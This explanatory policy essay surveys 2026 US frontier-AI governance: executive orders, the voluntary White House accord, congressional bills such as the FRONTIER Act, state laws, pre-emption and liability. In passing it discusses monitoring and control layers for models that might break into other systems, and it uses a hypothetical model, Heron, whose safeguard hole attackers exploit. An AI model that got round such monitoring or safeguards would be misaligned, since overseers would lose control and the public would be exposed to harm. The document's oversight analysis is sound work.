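Most of the safeguards against regulatory capture, such as a compulsory levy and the random assignment of evaluators, would need an act of Congress, and Congress has not passed one for frontier AI. By late 2026 three states had passed binding laws, while the White House relied on executive orders, older statutes and voluntary agreements.

### What the president can do without Congress

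An executive order is the president's instruction to federal agencies. A president can use one to have an agency write tests for AI models, or to stop departments from buying models that skip them. But an order can't place a new duty on a private company unless a statute gives the president that power. The Supreme Court applied this limit in 1952 when it ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize steel mills to head off a strike during the Korean War. President Biden could make developers report their test results in 2023 because he based that part of his order on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence.

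In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared a planned executive order to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) compares that remark with a leaked draft, which ruled out mandatory licensing. The draft's only compulsory provision required the attorney general to enforce a 1986 anti-hacking statute. The order Trump signed in June was also voluntary. The next day Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told the Treasury secretary that relying on voluntary participation would put the banking system at risk, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

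The Commerce Department interpreted an older statute surprisingly broadly when it put Fable under export controls, and a court might well have rejected that interpretation. A regulator that relied entirely on existing statutes for its powers would face the same dispute about its authority over every model.

Only Congress can make testing mandatory for every frontier developer in the country, fine those that refuse, give embedded evaluators a right of entry, impose a waiting period or exempt companies from antitrust law. Displacing state law also requires a federal statute, or a regulation based on one. Trump tried to get around that requirement in December 2025 by ordering the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. By June the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption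 Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

### The July watchdog plan and the September accord

The administration came closest to proposing a regulator in July, with the Treasury secretary's plan for a body like FINRA under the SEC. A Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal described it as an attempt to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and AI companies tired of improvised restrictions. Both industries would have helped set the safety standards. Trump had not yet reviewed the plan, and it was unclear which tests the body would run, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do. The plan seems to have stalled. The administration doesn't appear to have announced it, and by autumn the White House was offering the companies a voluntary accord.

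Trump rejected a slowdown on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for one. He told reporters in Ireland that guardrails were possible but that "negative forces" were warning of things that wouldn't happen, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. The next day he asked on Truth Social when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. He also called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). One answer to his question, from Stigler's theory of regulation, is that companies ask for rules that will hurt their rivals more than themselves.

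On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The document is one page long and commits each company to four layers of control:

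1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and sees that the company fixes the problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no standard test. If Heron's auditor found the maintenance trick, the developer would have promised to repair it, but no official could force the repair or delay the launch. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, replied that a company could simply stop being morally bound, Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

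The fourth layer might have some legal effect. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, let shareholders sue directors who ignore warnings about a critical safety risk. Boeing's directors settled such a suit over the 737 MAX for $237.5 million. Directors who received an auditor's report on Heron would struggle to claim that they had not been warned. But these suits come after the damage, and the money goes to the company rather than the victims.

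The signatories agreed to keep meeting to develop standards, which might later become law. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, without saying who would sit on it or what it could do.

### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the broadest proposal on 4 June. The 269-page draft of their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act also covered research, fraud and worker training. It would have given CAISI a permanent legal basis and $300 million over three years, Broadband Breakfast reported. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months. In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

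Software trade groups supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and consumer groups attacked its limits on the states. The leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft could not be "the basis for productive dialogue", according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

The draft also covered matters under the jurisdiction of as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it into separate bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of these bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, though some had wide support. The House Science Committee approved one, on the security of AI systems, 29 to 0. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which went to a different committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on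 a combined bill in December.

| Proposal | Who would act | Strongest power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | CAISI, with licensed private auditors | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day | Split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act | A new under secretary of commerce, with licensed private verifiers; the commerce secretary in emergencies | Temporary orders to stop development, internal use or release | In committee; Trahan is revising it |
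| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department, with registered evaluators | A court order to suspend a model | Anthropic has shared it with members of Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, by direct prohibition | A permanent ban, plus a pause until federal rules exist | Sanders and Casar have introduced it |
| ARI's blueprint | One or more federal agencies | Immediate emergency orders, including recall | No bill yet |

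The Sanders-Casar ban covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance", WLRN reported. Models already do this in many fields but not in others, so a court would need to know how many fields are enough for the ban to apply.

The other proposals differ most in how they handle an emergency. If a verifier learned that attackers were using Heron to plan a blackout, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend Heron at once for up to 45 days. After that, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the secretary could issue a 90-day order and renew it with a new finding of danger. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. ARI would also let a senior official act immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Under Anthropic's draft,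 Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could act, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

A judge can act within hours when the danger is obvious, so in this case the three proposals might work almost equally well. But if the experts disagreed, Heron would stay online during the argument under Anthropic's draft and go offline under the other two. ARI's version seems the best compromise, because officials can act quickly but must defend their decision within days. Forty-five days is a long time to keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding.

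The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, and Anthropic's draft use almost the same figures for a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage). Anthropic's draft would require a foreseeable and imminent danger of that harm. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material, and calls it imminent if it is "present or impending". Read literally, this would let the secretary act on a risk that exists today even if the harm might be years away. Lawyers for the affected company would argue that "imminent" must mean more than that, so Congress should settle the point in the bill.

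The FRONTIER Act would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like an answer to the export order against Fable, but it may be incomplete because officials could cite other grounds, such as use by a foreign intelligence service.

For the largest developers, the bill's private verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose the model Heron would bring $200 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so Heron would pass. Many people would find a 1% chance of such a disaster unacceptable however large the benefits. Its developer would also supply most of the evidence for the $200 billion estimate.

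ARI would have government examiners judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and would never allow that decision to be delegated. Private verifiers could later check whether developers follow their own plans, but only in areas where the government had certified that enough qualified firms existed. ARI would also require quarterly reports on how far each company had automated its AI research, including how much of the AI's output people check. Companies would have to report any big change within four business days. None of the other proposals in the table covers research inside the companies in as much detail.

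### After the midterm elections

Several narrower bills failed to get through the Senate in September. Senator John Kennedy wanted to require advanced models to have a "kill switch" operated by the company, not the government. He asked for unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can block, and his fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it on 16 September. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software for prescribing drugs, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A Republican objection also stopped an AI safety bill from Warner, as Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Talks on a bipartisan Senate bill had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

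In November the Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Politico reported that Trahan might now advance a stronger FRONTIER Act without Obernolte. Her new version would add disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement.

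The new majorities won't be enough by themselves. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. To override a veto by Trump, they would need two thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Every bill the old Congress hasn't passed also expires when that Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act and all the others.

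Democrats also disagree among themselves. Sanders and Casar want a ban, while Trahan wants audits, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel because it would take work from their committees. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more state governments.

### What three states already require

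California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent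 audits, which begin in 2028.

None of the three gives officials the general veto over releases that Amodei wants. If Heron's developer had promised in its framework never to release a model with a known hole in its safeguards, California could fine it for breaking that promise. A developer with a vaguer framework would be safer from fines. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate safety policy, which suggests a company might treat the legal document as paperwork. The Illinois audits should help, but an auditor who checks only whether a company keeps its promises can't do much about weak promises. Federal minimum standards like those ARI proposes would fill that gap.

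### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

Pre-emption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Industry supporters argue that companies sell the same model everywhere, and that 50 sets of rules would waste effort and let the strictest state set the rules for the rest. States also lack the federal government's classified information and testing staff. Opponents answer that states acted while Congress did nothing, and that a weak federal law could stop states from doing more.

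Congress has refused to override state AI laws when few federal rules would replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to override them through the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The 2026 proposals would introduce federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws.

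OpenAI would base those rules on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which it sees as an emerging consensus that Congress could turn into a national framework. This is a sensible way to draft a bill, since the companies are already preparing to comply with those laws. But the similarity of the three laws also weakens the case for overriding them. A developer that reports every incident within 24 hours when lives are in danger and within 72 hours otherwise meets both the New York and the California deadlines. If a company can't obey both a state law and a federal one, the federal law already prevails, even without a clause overriding state law.

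The scope of a pre-emption clause determines how much authority states lose. The Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on how companies develop models, so Illinois could not have imposed its own waiting period on internal research. The FRONTIER Act's clause covers only transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, which might leave room for a state waiting period. Trahan's revision would displace only state laws that are less strict than the federal one.

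ARI would go further towards making federal law a floor for state rules. Compliance with federal law would satisfy a state rule only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well, and states could always demand more. The federal system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. This would force Congress to reconsider rules written for an unfamiliar technology, but it would also let opponents end the system by blocking renewal. Some protection would remain if they succeeded, because ARI would leave state laws in place.

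Amodei wrote in November that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Anthropic's October draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" when it appeared, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. By the end of November he was much harsher, saying that the draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported and that it did none of the sensible things in Amodei's essay, according to Common Dreams. Bullock proposed a fair test, which is for someone to write the strong bill the essay describes and ask Anthropic to endorse it. Trahan's revised bill may provide an early version of that test.

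### Paying for harm

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would rely on legal liability for harm. He objects to letting AI companies help write their own regulations and to giving them an antitrust exemption. At a hearing on 30 September, he said the people who made an AI agent should be responsible if it crashes a hospital's computers, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

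Liability can work without a regulator that understands the technology. Suppose that repairing Heron's safeguards would cost $10 million and reduce the chance of a $5 billion blackout by one percentage point, preventing $50 million of expected damage. A company that expected to pay for the blackout would make the repair without an order, and it knows more about its own model than an official would.

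Liability gives a company too little incentive to prevent harm when the damage would exceed the company's value. Suppose a $200 million precaution would cut the chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by one in 10,000. It would prevent $1 billion of expected damage, so the public would want the company to take it. But a company worth $965 billion, as investors valued Anthropic in May, can't lose more than that, so the precaution would save its owners at most about $97 million in expected losses, less than half its cost. Victims might also struggle to prove which model an attacker had used, or a court might put most of the blame on the attacker.

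Hawley compared AI with other faulty products, whose makers can often be liable for a defect even if they were careful. The bill he described is narrower. It would make companies liable for designing an agent recklessly and users liable for deploying one recklessly. Recklessness is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness, for which American companies can already be sued, so victims could end up worse off if the bill replaced existing law instead of adding to it. His plan for criminal charges might deter companies more. Prosecutors could charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and failed to build reasonable safeguards.

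Amodei wants both regulation and liability. He wrote that companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault, but that liability alone can't ensure safety. Regulation is most useful for disasters that no company could pay for, such as a pandemic. Lawsuits can deal with the smaller and more varied harms that a regulator limited to catastrophes would not cover.

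### Whether a passed test should protect the company

A developer whose model has passed a federal test will want to tell a jury that the government approved it. The argument for shielding the developer from lawsuits is that experts have already weighed the risk, and that companies would submit to testing more willingly if it protected them from unpredictable damages. The Supreme Court has reached different results on whether federal approval blocks state lawsuits. In 2008 it ruled that Food and Drug Administration approval of certain high-risk medical devices blocks many state lawsuits over their safety, because the statute contained a pre-emption clause. In 2009 it let a patient sue over a drug's warning label that the agency had approved.

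Amodei writes that compliance with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. This answers, at least for his own proposal, Sacks's suspicion that the developers want official approval as a substitute for product liability. ARI agrees with Amodei, and would not let a good evaluation result create even a presumption in the company's favour. It would give private evaluators some protection from liability while government examiners duplicated their work, but remove it once the public depended on the evaluators.

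Amodei and ARI have the better argument, because a test covers only the model as it was on one date and the attacks the testers thought of. If Heron passed in March and its developer learned of the maintenance trick in April, a liability shield would give the developer less reason to fix the model. Without a shield, a court could still treat the passed test as evidence that the developer had been careful, and give it less weight if the developer had withheld something from the testers.

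If Congress passed a loosely worded ban on state regulation of AI, it might also unintentionally stop injured people from suing, because most American liability law is state law. The FRONTIER Act guards against this by preserving laws that apply to everyone, which should include the ordinary duty to take reasonable care.
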